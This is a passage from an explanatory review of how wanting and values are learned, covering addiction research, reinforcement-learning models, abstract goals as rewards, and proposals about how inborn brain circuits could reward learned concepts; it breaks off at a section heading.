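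The evidence that drug cues attract animals is mixed. Kearns and Weiss (2004), in *Sign-tracking (autoshaping) in rats*, found that rats readily approached a lever that signalled food, but not one that signalled a cocaine injection, at any of three doses. Later experiments did find approach to cocaine and opioid cues, and this approach depended on dopamine. A cue can therefore have one of the three properties without clearly having the others.

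Drug cues can also restart drug seeking after extinction, as they did in a cocaine experiment discussed below.

### Sensitisation in animals

Early studies of sensitisation mostly measured how much more rats moved about after repeated doses, which is weak evidence of how much they wanted the drug. Later experiments measured dopamine and motivation. In one that Robinson and Berridge describe in the opioid review, rats received morphine for 10 days. A low dose given 3 or 30 days after the treatment ended released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens than in rats that had not had the treatment.

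Other researchers tested whether earlier morphine treatment made rats quicker to prefer a place where they received the drug. It did when training began 3, 10 or 21 days after the earlier treatment, but not when it began after one day. Withdrawal and tolerance seem to hide sensitisation at first. This explanation may be true, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because its supporters can attribute a negative result to testing too early. Researchers can make the theory easier to test by fixing the waiting period in advance.

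The pattern of drug use can matter more than the amount. In one procedure, rats can take cocaine for 5 minutes at a time, with 25-minute breaks. These rats take much less cocaine than rats with continuous access for six hours or more, yet they later work harder for it and relapse more readily. Their dopamine response to the drug also increases, whereas rats with continuous access show a reduced response soon after they stop. If addiction came mainly from the body adapting to large amounts of a drug, the rats that took more should have been more motivated.

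### Wanting and liking in people

In a ten-year study of drinkers, people who developed alcohol use disorder reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. The theory predicts this pattern, though people's reports of wanting are only an indirect measure of incentive salience. Studies of drugs that suppress dopamine also support the theory, because these drugs reduced how much people wanted rewards but not how much they liked them.

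People can also seek a drug without noticing any effect from it. In an experiment by the psychologist Marian Fischman, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. The dose had no detectable effect on their feelings, heart or blood pressure. They insisted that both buttons were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge interpret this as unconscious "wanting". The drug may instead have strengthened the habit of pressing without making anything attractive, much as stimulating the substantia nigra did in rats.

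Brain imaging shows that drug cues have unusually strong effects in people with addiction. In heroin users, drug-related pictures activated the nucleus accumbens and connected regions more than pictures of appetising food did, while people who did not use heroin showed the opposite pattern. A meta-analysis found that each one-unit increase in measures of craving and response to cues was associated with more than double the odds of later drug use or relapse. But these studies don't show that drug use caused the strong responses, since people who respond strongly to reward cues may be more likely to become addicted.

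Experiments that give people a drug repeatedly avoid this problem. *The detrimental effects of emotional process dysregulation on decision-making in substance dependence* reports that people released more dopamine after repeated doses of amphetamine. Such experiments show that sensitisation can occur in humans, but researchers cannot ethically continue them until anyone becomes addicted.

### Parkinson's patients who acquire new desires

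Treatment for Parkinson's disease comes closer to such an experiment. The disease destroys dopamine neurons, and unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or gamble compulsively. Some patients take medicines that stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Estimates of how many of them then develop strong new urges run as high as 45%, which includes people whose urges never become an addiction. These urges can lead to compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or sex.

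Some patients crave L-dopa, a medicine that the brain turns into dopamine, and take far more than their doctors prescribe. They do not seem to like it more than other patients do. In one brain-imaging study, the amount of dopamine that L-dopa released in such patients correlated with how compulsively they wanted the drug but not with how much they liked it.

The medicines can cause a general increase in motivation that becomes attached to one activity among many, and the size of the increase doesn't explain which one. One woman with Parkinson's disease received electrical stimulation of a deep brain region together with L-dopa. In the first weeks she was euphoric, fell in love with two neurologists and tried to hug and kiss people. Over time, her urges narrowed to a persistent addiction to shopping. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a patient's history and the rewards they encounter during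 treatment determine which activity they come to want, but researchers know very little about how this happens.

### A prediction error that learning cannot cancel

Value can also outgrow a reward without any sensitisation. In 2004 Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, showed this with a small change to temporal-difference learning. Redish assumed that a drug causes, on top of its ordinary reward, a surge of dopamine, D, which acts as a prediction error however well the learner expects the drug. In slightly simplified form, the error is

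δ = the larger of [r + γV(next) − V(now) + D] and [D]

Suppose the drug is worth 1 as an ordinary reward and D is 0.025, the figures Redish used in one simulation. Suppose also that the learning rate is 0.2 and nothing of value follows the drug. The value of the situation that leads to the drug climbs past 1 after 17 doses. From then on the error is 0.025, so each dose adds 0.005. After about 200 more doses the value reaches 2, although the reward is still worth 1. The learner would by then choose the drug about as often as it would choose a natural reward twice as large.

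The value keeps growing because the error can never fall below D. If the drug instead added 0.025 to the ordinary error, the value would level off at 1.025, and the drug would act like a slightly bigger reward. Redish thought it highly unlikely that values in a real brain grow without limit. In another simulation, he made dopamine 1% less effective with each dose. The values then stayed finite, and the model otherwise behaved in much the same way.

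The model predicts that blocking will fail for drug cues. Suppose a light already predicts cocaine fully, and an experimenter adds a tone. The error is still D, not 0 as it would be with food, so the tone should gain value on every trial. Leigh Panlilio, Eric Thorndike and Charles Schindler tested this in rats in 2007 and found that the established cue did block learning about the new one.

This result is stronger evidence against a large D than against a small one. With the numbers above, a tone would gain only 0.1 over 20 pairings, while a tone that started level with the light would reach about 0.5. An experimenter would therefore see substantial blocking under either theory.

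Marks, Kearns and colleagues (2010), in *Learning that a cocaine reward is smaller than expected*, tested a prediction of Redish's formula that does not depend on the size of D. Since the error is always positive when the drug arrives, a smaller dose should never lower the value of the action that produces it. But the rats valued the action less when the dose shrank, apparently because their brains registered that the cocaine was worse than expected, which the formula rules out.

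Another prediction is better supported. Unlike a natural reward, a drug should keep causing a burst of dopamine after training, in addition to the burst at its cue. Researchers found both bursts in rats that had learned to associate a signal with cocaine. *Disordered gambling* notes that tests in humans have given less clear results. So cocaine may well produce dopamine that expectation does not cancel, but that dopamine does not seem to affect learning the way an always-positive prediction error would.

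### Rival explanations

*Opponent-process theory* is a current version of the older explanation that withdrawal drives addiction. According to this theory, a drug's pleasant effect sets off an unpleasant reaction, which grows with repeated use until people take the drug mainly for relief. Robinson and Berridge agree that many people take drugs for relief. But cocaine is highly addictive even though its withdrawal symptoms can be fairly mild and brief, and people relapse even when they feel well. Withdrawal may also make drug cues more attractive, just as hunger makes food cues more attractive, so relapse during withdrawal fits Robinson and Berridge's theory as well as opponent-process theory.

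Others explain addiction as habit. The psychologist Edwin Guthrie once told a visitor that eating an apple was a splendid way to avoid smoking, but he was smoking as he said it, because he had always lit a cigarette after eating. Animal experiments give this view some support. When researchers made rats ill after the rats drank sugar water, the rats worked less for it, but the same treatment did not reduce their work for sugar water that contained cocaine.

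Robinson and Berridge reply that persistence after devaluation could also come from excessive "wanting". They add that people with addiction often have to find money, locate a dealer and negotiate a purchase, which requires flexible planning. This is a strong argument against habit as a complete explanation, though a person could plan the purchase and then take the drug out of habit.

Some habit theorists have added that addictive habits have a special "Must Do!" quality. This makes habit theory more realistic but brings it closer to Robinson and Berridge's theory, because an urge that a person *must* act on sounds like a form of motivation.

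Addiction may also weaken control over urges. In *The selective D3Receptor antagonist VK4-116 reverses loss of insight*, rats that had previously taken cocaine were worse at the two-step inference in sensory preconditioning. A drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor restored this ability. An animal that struggles to work out consequences might rely more on stored values, including outdated ones. Robinson and Berridge accept that impaired control contributes to addiction but argue that it does not explain why the urge is so strong.

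Finally, some theorists see addiction as a choice like any other. Drug users do respond to ordinary incentives. They buy less when prices rise, and in experiments they choose cocaine less often when the alternative is a larger sum of money. Holton and Berridge (2014) discuss the opposite extreme, an alcoholic whom William James quoted as saying he would walk in front of a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum, though they add that James may have made him up.

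Robinson and Berridge respond that a compulsion can act through a person's choices, without overriding them, by making one option extremely attractive. A starving person, for example, can refuse food once or several times but is unlikely to refuse every time. Both sides can accept the evidence on prices and money, so they disagree mostly about whether to call such a strong desire compulsive.

### Does the theory fit opioids?

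Incentive-sensitisation theory relies heavily on experiments with cocaine and amphetamine. Critics argue that it does not apply to opioids such as heroin, because rats whose dopamine systems are damaged or blocked by drugs often take less cocaine but keep taking opioids. Even mice that cannot make dopamine learn to prefer a place where they received morphine.

In the 2026 review, Robinson and Berridge reply that the damage was usually too small. Rats and people can behave fairly normally until they have lost 80–90% of their dopamine, but the losses in two of the opioid studies were 17% and 50–70%. In more recent experiments, silencing dopamine neurons did reduce heroin taking. The reply is convincing about partial damage but does not explain the mice without dopamine, which Robinson and Berridge list as an exception.

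The evidence that opioids increase dopamine release in humans is thin. Researchers estimate dopamine release with brain scans that track a radioactive tracer, which dopamine displaces from its receptors. Two studies found that opioids increased dopamine release and two found no increase. Morphine displaced only 8–9% of the tracer, but the method is so insensitive that this might reflect a nearly fivefold rise in dopamine. Both studies that found no increase tested long-term heroin users a day after their last dose of methadone, a substitute opioid, when tolerance could have hidden a response. A further study of a different opioid found tentative signs of a decrease.

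Robinson and Berridge conclude that the theory covers opioids. Animal studies provide reasonable evidence that opioids can sensitise dopamine release, but Robinson and Berridge know of no experiment that has tested this in people. They also describe studies in which rats with intermittent access to heroin took more of it than rats with continuous access. Sensitisation, withdrawal or both could explain the greater motivation of the rats with intermittent access.

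### What can weaken a drug cue

If a drug cue were only a means to the drug, making the drug unappealing should make the cue unappealing too. Mo, Fex and colleagues (2025), in *The mesolimbic reward pathway is necessary for disruptions in cocaine-seeking behavior*, tried to make cocaine unappealing to rats. The rats first learned to press a lever for cocaine, which always came with a tone and a light. In a different box, they then encountered the tone and light ten times without cocaine, and immediately received an injection that made them ill. The researchers hoped that the cue would remind the rats of cocaine and that the rats would associate the illness with that memory.

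The next day, the rats returned to the first box, where presses produced neither cocaine nor the cue. The seven rats that had become ill pressed much less than nine rats that had received a harmless injection. In a separate comparison, illness without the cue did not have this effect. The treatment also did not reduce pressing when the researchers silenced neurons that run from the ventral tegmental area to the accumbens during the cue and the illness. Weakening the search for cocaine thus seems to require the same pathway that helps cues become attractive.

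But the cue still motivated the rats. After further sessions without rewards had reduced the pressing, the researchers let presses produce the tone and light again. All groups resumed pressing, and earlier illness made no clear difference, even when the rats were injected with cocaine before the session. This is surprising because the rats had become ill just after the cue was presented. Mo and colleagues suggest that the rats may have associated the illness with the box where they used to take cocaine.

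The result resembles the experiments in which rats worked for a food cue after the food had made them ill, but it is weaker evidence that the cue had become a goal in itself. The rats in this study pressed a familiar lever, so an old habit could have contributed. The effect of the illness could also have faded over the extinction sessions, which averaged about seven, and the groups were small enough that a moderate difference could have gone undetected.

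A competing reward can also weaken a drug cue. *Preventive Strength of Dyadic Social Interaction* reports that mice lost their preference for a place associated with cocaine after spending four 15-minute sessions with another mouse in a different place. The social contact also helped keep the preference from returning, but four more cocaine sessions brought it back.

Craving also depends on context. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight and begin to crave cigarettes towards its end, when they will soon be able to smoke. A cue that no longer attracts someone in one setting may still do so in another, so a treatment that works in a clinic may fail at home.

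People may differ in how strongly cues attract them, as sign-tracking and goal-tracking rats do. In *Human sign-tracking and its relationship with attentional biases for alcohol*, Heck, Lesenfants and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 159 volunteers while a patterned rectangle signalled that a coin worth points would appear elsewhere on the screen. About 14% looked mostly at the signal, 57% looked mostly at the place where the coin would appear, and the rest fell in between.

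When the volunteers later saw pairs of pictures, the signal-watchers looked first at the alcohol picture slightly more often than the in-between group, but not reliably more often than those who watched for the coin. The three groups did not differ clearly in how much they drank. The study did not try to weaken any cue, and points on a screen are a much weaker reward than food or alcohol. Still, the results give little reason to think that a short eye-tracking test can identify people who will find drug cues hard to resist.

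### From addiction to ordinary values

Addiction is good evidence that "wanting" can grow without a matching increase in pleasure, so a theory in which things gain value only by giving more pleasure cannot be right in general. It is less clear that money or tradition gains value in the same way. Drugs act chemically on the dopamine system even when a person fully expects them. Social approval has no such direct chemical effect, so learning should stop adding to its value once it arrives exactly as expected.

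*Disordered gambling* describes gambling as a problem for Redish's model, since gamblers can become addicted without taking any drug. This may be because wins remain unpredictable, so they keep producing prediction errors and dopamine. Robinson and Berridge report that uncertain rewards can also sensitise animals to amphetamine. Approval and fame are unpredictable too, which might help make them more attractive than their average benefits justify. However, nobody has shown that ordinary values develop this way.

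Addiction also casts doubt on Mill's argument that a growing desire for money shows that money has become an end. Desire for a drug can grow in the same way, but many people with an addiction want to be rid of that desire, and some people refuse to try a drug because they fear developing one. A growing desire might reflect only a stronger pull towards something. We would also need to know whether a miser plans to keep pursuing money when no coins are in sight, and whether he would give up the desire if he could, to tell whether money is one of his ends in a fuller sense.

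## Experiments on people with abstract goals and symbols as rewards

The animals in the experiments so far learned to value tones, lights and levers that were repeatedly paired with food, drugs or brain stimulation. People can apparently learn to value something without this pairing. If a teacher announces that a blue sticker means a correct answer, children can start trying to earn blue stickers at once. Researchers have tested whether outcomes that count as success only because an experimenter says so can teach people the way rewards do, and whether the brain's reward circuits respond to them.

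### Images that count as success

McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2021), in *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes*, compared learning from points with learning from abstract images. People had to learn by trial and error which choices were right, and the experimenters told them which images counted as success. The images were new, so nobody could have learned to value them beforehand, but they still worked as a substitute for rewards. Brain scans showed reliable reward-like signals in dopamine-related circuits. Prefrontal activity linked to executive function, the abilities used to hold a goal in mind and act on it, may have helped shape these signals.

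Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, closely replicated the behavioural result and looked for its limits. Students had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, the right key produced "+1" and a wrong key "+0". In others, each trial began with two fractal patterns, one labelled as the goal, and the right key produced the goal pattern, so they had to remember which pattern was the goal to know whether they had pressed the right key. Students learned even when the patterns changed on every trial, though less well than from points.

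Slow conditioning can hardly explain this speed. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, a pattern that has never appeared before has a value of 0, so producing it should teach the student nothing. Even if the label "Goal" already has value and passes some of it to the pattern, as a trained light does to a new tone, one pairing at a learning rate of 0.2 would give the pattern only about a fifth of the label's value. A rate close to 1 would pass on nearly all of it, but it would also overwrite most of what the learner had learned before, which seems more like short-term memory than conditioning.

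Molinaro and Collins propose that people first hold the goal in working memory, which keeps a few items ready for immediate use, and compare each outcome with it. This uses up capacity they need to learn the keys. In an experiment with 54 students, each block used one to four pairs of patterns, and the students learned less when there were more pairs. Even with a single pair, their accuracy was roughly 3 to 10 percentage points lower than when they were rewarded with points. The students recognised goal patterns about as reliably as points, which counts against McDougle and colleagues' suggestion that people sometimes forget or fail to recognise the goal.

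With practice, people may replace a list of goals with a simple rule. In another experiment, 51 students saw eight shapes per block, four of which were goals. In some blocks, one feature, such as being filled in, marked all four goals. In others, the students had to consider shape, colour and filling together. The goals appeared equally often in both kinds of block, but the students learned the keys better when one feature was enough. Molinaro and Collins call replacing the list with a rule *reward function compression*, and argue that a simple rule can move into long-term memory and free working memory for learning.

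A conditioning model that stores a value for each feature would also predict this result. If all the goals are filled in, being filled in is the only feature that occurs more often with success than without it, so it should gain value. In the harder blocks, every feature belonged to two goals and two other shapes, so no single feature could gain value. Another experiment is better evidence against slow conditioning, because showing goal images more often within a block did not improve learning.

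Gradual learning may still add value to an instructed goal. When the goal images stayed the same throughout the task, students who initially had no preference came to prefer them to the other images. Students also learned less well when the same image was a goal on some trials and not on others. Molinaro and Collins attribute this to the lack of a consistent rule, but it could also happen if the images kept some value from the trials on which they had been goals.

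The students may have wanted the images only as a means to something else. Rigoli points out that people may follow instructions to win social approval, and these students also received course credit. To show that people had come to want an image for its own sake, an experimenter would have to tell them that it no longer counts and see whether they still try to produce it.

### What a reward-like brain signal can mean

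In most studies of choice, people try to pick the best option, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fits their goal. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019), in *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*, separated reward from fit with the goal by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option. Choices and brain activity then depended more on fit with the goal than on reward, although a separate signal tracked reward. Some of the brain activity that researchers had interpreted as a response to reward may therefore be a response to how well an option fits the goal.

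Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, found that signals in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, reflected both stored values and values people had worked out by planning. So a response there to a goal image does not show that the image itself has a stored value.

People can work out a value for something they have never experienced. In 2013 Helen Barron, Raymond Dolan and Timothy Behrens asked people to judge foods that combined familiar ingredients in unfamiliar ways. Brain scans suggested that people imagined each new food by recalling its ingredients together, using the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, a structure important for memory. A new concept could get its first value this way, without ever having been paired with a reward. But that value is a prediction of how good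 the food will be, so it does not give people a new kind of goal that they value for its own sake.

### Steps on the way to a goal

*A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Ribas-Fernandes, Solway and colleagues, 2011) tested whether intermediate steps towards a goal cause their own prediction errors. Volunteers steered a truck on a screen to a package and then to a house. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a task like this into parts and gives a program an internal *pseudo-reward* for completing each one. The pseudo-reward for reaching the package would teach the program how to get there, but only the delivery would earn real reward.

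The package sometimes jumped further from the truck but closer to the house, which left the route the same length. Suppose the route is 10 steps, and the package moves from 4 steps away from the truck to 7. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of making the delivery stays at 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so an ordinary learner has no prediction error. The value of reaching the package drops from 0.66 to 0.48, so a hierarchical learner has a negative prediction error.

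In nine volunteers, these jumps produced an electrical response at the scalp similar to the one that follows disappointing feedback. In brain scans of 30 others, activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, rose with the size of the predicted error. In another 14, jumps that brought the package closer to the truck activated the right nucleus accumbens but not the left.

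If these responses occurred because reaching the package had become a small reward in itself, people should prefer packages they can reach sooner. Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues had another 22 volunteers choose between two packages. The length of the whole route strongly affected their choices, but the distance to the package made no detectable difference (p = 0.43). The volunteers seem to have treated the package as a means to an end. A pseudo-reward therefore resembles a potential in reward shaping, since it can guide each step without changing which plan is best.

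*Divide and Conquer* (Diuk, Schapiro and colleagues, 2013) describes a gambling game that produces two prediction errors at once. On each trial, players chose a casino, saw a target number of points and played two of its four slot machines. They won 10 cents if they reached the target and lost 10 cents if they missed it. A player who needed one more point and expected four might get two, which is fewer than expected from the machine but enough to win the casino. In 28 players, activity in the ventral striatum reflected both errors. Points beyond the target earned nothing, but they helped players judge which machine to choose next time, so players had a reason to track points without wanting them for their own sake.

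*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that people weigh costs and benefits carefully when choosing a goal, but that once they have committed to it, progress towards it dominates what they value. This would explain why a step can matter so much to someone working on it, and why the distance to the package could affect people's brain activity during a delivery but not their choice of package beforehand. If the theory is right, a person's strong motivation during a task is poor evidence that they would choose it again.

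### Money and praise

In 1953 the behaviourist B. F. Skinner suggested that a stimulus becomes more valuable if it has accompanied several kinds of primary reward, such as food and water, rather than one. His examples of these *generalised reinforcers* included money, high grades and remarks such as "This is very good". The idea is plausible, but according to Rigoli, experiments have given it modest support at best.

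Rigoli proposes that the number of contexts matters instead. Someone who spends money in the markets of several towns should come to value it more than someone who spends it in only one. Some circumstantial evidence fits this, but nobody has tested it systematically.

Even if Skinner was right, people need not want money for its own sake. A token that buys only food is worth little after a meal, but one that also buys water is still useful to someone who is thirsty. Suppose food and water are each worth 0.5, and being full but thirsty multiplies the value of food by 0.1 and that of water by 2. The food token then has a motivational force of 0.05, and a token that buys either has a force of 1. People could therefore work harder for money simply because they nearly always need something it buys.

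Praise is even harder to separate from its benefits, because young children's interest in other people suggests that approval may be partly a primary reward.

### Ends copied from other people

People may also adopt a goal because they see others pursue it, which Rigoli calls *imitative incentive learning*. This differs from learning by watching others how to get something one already wants. In an experiment by Albert Bandura and colleagues, children who saw a film of someone earning a reward for attacking a doll became more likely to attack it themselves, but they may have learned only that attacking the doll earns a reward.

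Most other experiments also have a possible simpler explanation. In one, people who read about someone trying to earn money then pursued money more themselves, but only if they already cared about it, so the story probably reminded them of a goal they had. In another, people chose between smaller, earlier rewards and larger, later ones for a partner, and learned the partner's preferences from feedback. Their own choices then shifted towards the partner's, but the feedback may have acted as approval or disapproval.

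Rigoli finds the best evidence in an experiment by Greer and Singer-Dudek (2008) with children aged three to five. At first, receiving a plastic disc for correct answers did not improve the children's performance. They then watched other children receive discs, without seeing what those children had done to earn them. Afterwards, receiving discs improved their performance.

Rigoli concludes that the disc had become an end, since the children had never seen it lead to anything else. This conclusion is too strong, because a child who sees others receiving discs might reasonably guess that discs are good for something. Rigoli is more cautious about a similar experiment, in which children watched others receive a visual cue followed by a reward. In that case, Rigoli accepts that only devaluing the reward could show whether the children wanted the cue for itself.

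### Goals for an hour and ends for years

Nearly all of these experiments study goals that people adopt for a session. The images, packages and casino points mattered to the volunteers because of the instructions, and presumably stopped mattering when the session ended. Nobody told the children to want plastic discs, but that experiment tested only whether discs improved their performance after they had watched their peers, not whether they had developed a lasting desire for the discs for their own sake.

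In *Reward Reinforcement Creates Enduring Facilitation of Goal-directed Behavior*, Ballard, Waskom and colleagues (2024) tested whether rewarding an abstract rule has an effect that outlasts the reward, at least briefly. The 86 participants saw a cloud of moving shapes on each trial, and a symbol told them whether to judge its colour, shape or direction of movement. Correct answers earned a reward 85% of the time under one rule and 15% under the other two. All three rules used the same two keys, and every cloud had all three features, so the rewards favoured a rule rather than a particular stimulus or key press.

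After a six-minute break, people continued without rewards, having known from the start of the session that the rewards would stop. They were still more accurate under the rule that had been rewarded most, and almost 2% faster. Reward can therefore strengthen something as abstract as a rule. But people had to apply whichever rule the symbol indicated, so the experiment measured how well they used the rule, not how much they wanted to follow it. Ballard and colleagues also found no clear sign that people had become less able to switch to the other rules.

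Evidence about ends that last for years comes mostly from research on people's ethical values. According to Rigoli, people acquire these values mainly in childhood and adolescence and largely keep them as adults. This research doesn't show which kind of learning produced the values or whether they would last without rewards. For example, someone who respects tradition at both 15 and 50 may have lived among people who approved of it the whole time.

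### From particular customs to an abstract value

Rigoli conjectures that people come to value an end such as respecting tradition because the brain infers it from particular customs that brought approval. Generosity and humility might gain value in the same way. Nobody has tested this, and Rigoli acknowledges that how the inference would work is unclear, since researchers have studied conditioned reinforcement with concrete things such as lights and sounds.

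Parts of the process seem realistic. Molinaro and Collins' students benefited from a feature their goals shared, although nobody had told them to look for one, and Ballard and colleagues' volunteers got better at applying a rewarded rule. But neither experiment tested whether people would pursue the shared feature or the rule in a new situation after it had stopped being useful.

An abstract concept would also have to compete for value with everything else that accompanied the reward. Ben-Artzi, Luria and Shahar (2022), in *Working memory capacity estimates moderate value learning for outcome-irrelevant features*, studied 174 people in a task where the choice of response key did not affect how much money they would win. People still tended to assign value to the keys, even though instructions and practice had made clear that they were irrelevant. Those with greater working memory capacity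 did so less.

A game that people play over several weeks could test the conjecture. Players run a village and decide what to do with its old bridge, orchard and festival. They earn coins that they can spend on snacks. Half the players, chosen at random, earn coins for keeping old things and the other half for replacing them, but the game never mentions a principle. Random assignment is important because people already have views about tradition.

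The experimenters then make the coins worthless and let everyone play without payment until they say they no longer expect any. Finally, each player decides in private whether to give up some free time to save an old clock that hasn't appeared in the game before. If players who earned coins for keeping old things save the clock more often than the other group, preserving old things has probably gained value that no longer depends on the coins. If they protect the bridge but not the clock, only the particular things have gained value. If the two groups no longer differ, keeping old things was probably just a means to get coins.

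The experimenters could also test which concept gained the value. If all the old things in training were wooden and all their replacements were metal, a later choice between an old metal clock and a new wooden one would show whether players cared more about age or wood. Repeating the choice a year later would show whether the game had left them with a lasting end or only a goal that soon faded.

Some players might say they expect no coins but still act out of a vague hope of getting some, and brain scans might help to identify them. Stein, Ruge and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the link between anticipatory outcome encoding in the brain and goal-directed behavior*, scanned 59 people in an experiment that devalued some outcomes. Activity in part of the left prefrontal cortex carried information about which outcome a person was anticipating. People with a stronger signal in part of this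 area adjusted their behaviour more after devaluation. If this preliminary result holds up, a similar scan could help to show whether a player who saves the clock is still anticipating coins.

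## How inborn circuits could reward concepts they were not built to recognise

Approval may be partly a primary reward for people, but it is hard to see how genes could make it one. Sweetness is easier to explain, because sugar acts on receptors on the tongue, and genes can connect the nerves from those receptors to circuits that produce reward. People have no receptor for a friend's admiration. They learn of it from a glance, a joke or a remark that someone passes on, and each person's brain develops its own pattern of activity for "my friend admires me".

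In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, describes an acquaintance, Rita, whose remark about politics implies that she thinks you are stupid. Understanding the insult takes knowledge of Rita, politics and how people hint at things, yet the insult hurts immediately. If the brain learns to connect such remarks with hurt, we still need to explain what signal marks the connection as right, because a learning rule needs one.

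Byrnes argues that the desire for admiration is inborn. Children crave it very early, even when it brings them nothing else. Adults would be more pleased to hear that Tom Hanks secretly admires them than that an obscure official does, even if the official could help them more. The desire also varies in strength between people, much as sensitivity to pain does. These are everyday observations, and learning could explain some of them. Admiration from famous people often brings benefits, so people might learn to value it even when it brings none.

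### What genes can reach

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner argues that genes cannot directly reward or punish most kinds of thought. They can build a detector for cute faces, because signals from the eye arrive through nerve cells in predictable positions. But a child forms a concept of death from experience, and the cells that represent it probably differ from one brain to the next. Genes therefore can't build a circuit that detects thoughts of death and responds with fear. Turner applies the same argument to thoughts about family, status and cheating on a partner. Genes still influence these concepts indirectly, by shaping the brain that learns them.

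One commenter on *The heritability of human values* points out that people have about 25,000 genes and perhaps 100 trillion connections between brain cells, or about four billion connections per gene. Genes cannot specify every connection, but they might specify a few important ones.

Genes could wire a circuit to the concept of a person if that concept always formed in roughly the same place in the brain. Turner objects that people who are blind from birth develop very different functional areas. A circuit wired to the usual place would fail in them, yet they care about other people. This is a good argument against a circuit that depends on one location, but it doesn't rule out a brain with separate detectors for voices and touch. Turner at first put the chance that evolution had found some workaround below 4%, then at about 8%, and later at 3%.

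Nativists, who think much of the mind's content is inborn, start their argument from what an animal needs. In *Resolving the Debate on Innate Ideas*, Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett (2005) argue that natural selection can supply a mind with knowledge, just as experience can. An animal whose brain reliably develops useful categories will do better than one that has to consider every possibility. They believe that people have evolved specialised ways of thinking about mothers, predators, coalitions and social exchange. *The Co-Evolution of Concepts and Motivation* extends the argument to motives, since a fear of predators is useless to an animal that cannot recognise one.

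Genes can build circuits that compute something abstract. Carruthers, in *Innateness in Mind*, describes a desert ant that wanders until it finds food and then walks almost straight home across featureless sand. It works out the direction of home by combining its changes of heading, judged from the sun, with a rough count of its steps. But this circuit presumably gets its information from the same senses in every ant, so the example does not show how an inborn circuit could locate a concept that each brain learns for itself.

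The nativist argument shows that an inborn fear of predators needs some way to recognise them, but a crude detector that trains the rest of the brain could be enough. Carruthers would probably accept this, since he uses "innate" to mean "unlearned" and thinks that many innate systems are specialised for learning, including some that quickly pick up a culture's values.

### A crude detector that trains a predictor

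Byrnes develops the idea of a crude detector in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), which divides the brain into two parts. The *learning subsystem* includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* compares it to an artificial neural network that starts with random weights. The *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify in detail, including those that produce primary rewards.

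Both subsystems process what the eyes see. The cortex gradually learns to recognise spiders, while the superior colliculus, a part of the brainstem, responds to simple patterns of shape and movement. A scuttling spider sets off this inborn detector, making the person tense and alert. The detector makes mistakes, and may respond to a centipede or miss an oddly shaped spider that is sitting still.

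The reaction to the spider also trains a *short-term predictor*, which *Neuroscience of human social instincts* places mostly in small groups of neurons in the amygdala and nearby regions. The predictor receives signals from the cortex and learns to forecast the reaction. When the reaction is unexpected, the predictor strengthens its connections from the cortical cells that are active at the time. After a few encounters with spiders, the learned concept "spider" alone activates the predictor, even if the person only hears the word.

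The predictor's output then goes to the steering subsystem along a path that genes specify, and can set off the reaction by itself. Byrnes uses this to answer Turner's argument. Genes only need to determine what trains the predictor and where its output goes, so they don't need to find the concept of a spider in the cortex.

Unlike a critic, a short-term predictor forecasts one particular reaction, such as alarm or salivation.

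Such a predictor could easily learn the wrong thing. If someone is daydreaming about a singer when a spider runs past, thinking about the singer might later make them tense. Byrnes suggests that the inborn detector also forces the person's attention onto the spider, which ends the daydream before much learning takes place. If the spider is on a lamp, the predictor might still learn to respond slightly to lamps, until the person has seen enough lamps without spiders.

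### Why the fear of an unseen spider lasts

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes compares a spider a person can see with one they only know is nearby. Both may be dangerous, but only the visible spider sets off the inborn detector.

Suppose that seeing a spider produces a reward of −1. The value function has two inputs: "spider nearby", which is active whether the person sees the spider or only hears about it, and "spider in view", which is active only when the person sees it. If both are equally salient, the Rescorla-Wagner rule gives each a value of −0.5 after many sightings. So when the person first hears that there is a spider under the bed, the situation has a value of −0.5. The fear has generalised, but only in the learned values. Byrnes calls this generalisation downstream of the reward signal.

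This fear doesn't last. The unseen spider produces no negative reward, so the prediction error is +0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of "spider nearby" rises to −0.40, then to −0.32, and reaches about −0.05 after ten unseen spiders. Further sightings shift the lost value to "spider in view", so the person can eventually feel better about a spider by closing their eyes.

A predictor that acts before the reward signal prevents the fear from fading. Suppose the predictor has learned from the same sightings and produces half its full output when the person knows about the spider without seeing it. That output triggers half the usual reaction and an actual reward of −0.5. The value function already predicted −0.5, so the prediction error is 0 and the fear remains. Byrnes calls this generalisation upstream of the reward signal.

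| Situation | Value with spider in view | Value with spider known to be near |
|---|---|---|
| After many sightings | −1 | −0.50 |
| After ten unseen spiders, without a predictor | −0.55 | −0.05 |
| In the long run, without a predictor | −1 | 0 |
| In the long run, with a predictor | −1 | −0.50 |

The predictor's position alone isn't enough to make the fear last. If the predictor also learned when the person thought about a spider without seeing one, the inborn detector wouldn't respond, and this would gradually train the predictor to stop responding too. Byrnes therefore proposes that the predictor learns only while the person is paying attention to what they see. When they imagine or remember a spider, the predictor can still produce a reaction, but its connections don't change.

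Fears can fade, so the account also needs a mechanism for unlearning them. In Byrnes's sketch of a small child's fear of strangers, another inborn circuit calms the child when nothing bad has happened for a while. If the stranger stays and plays, this calm trains the child's predictors to expect safety. The extra circuit makes the account more realistic but harder to refute, because both lasting and fading fears now fit it.

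### Salt, sugar water and distance from the reward

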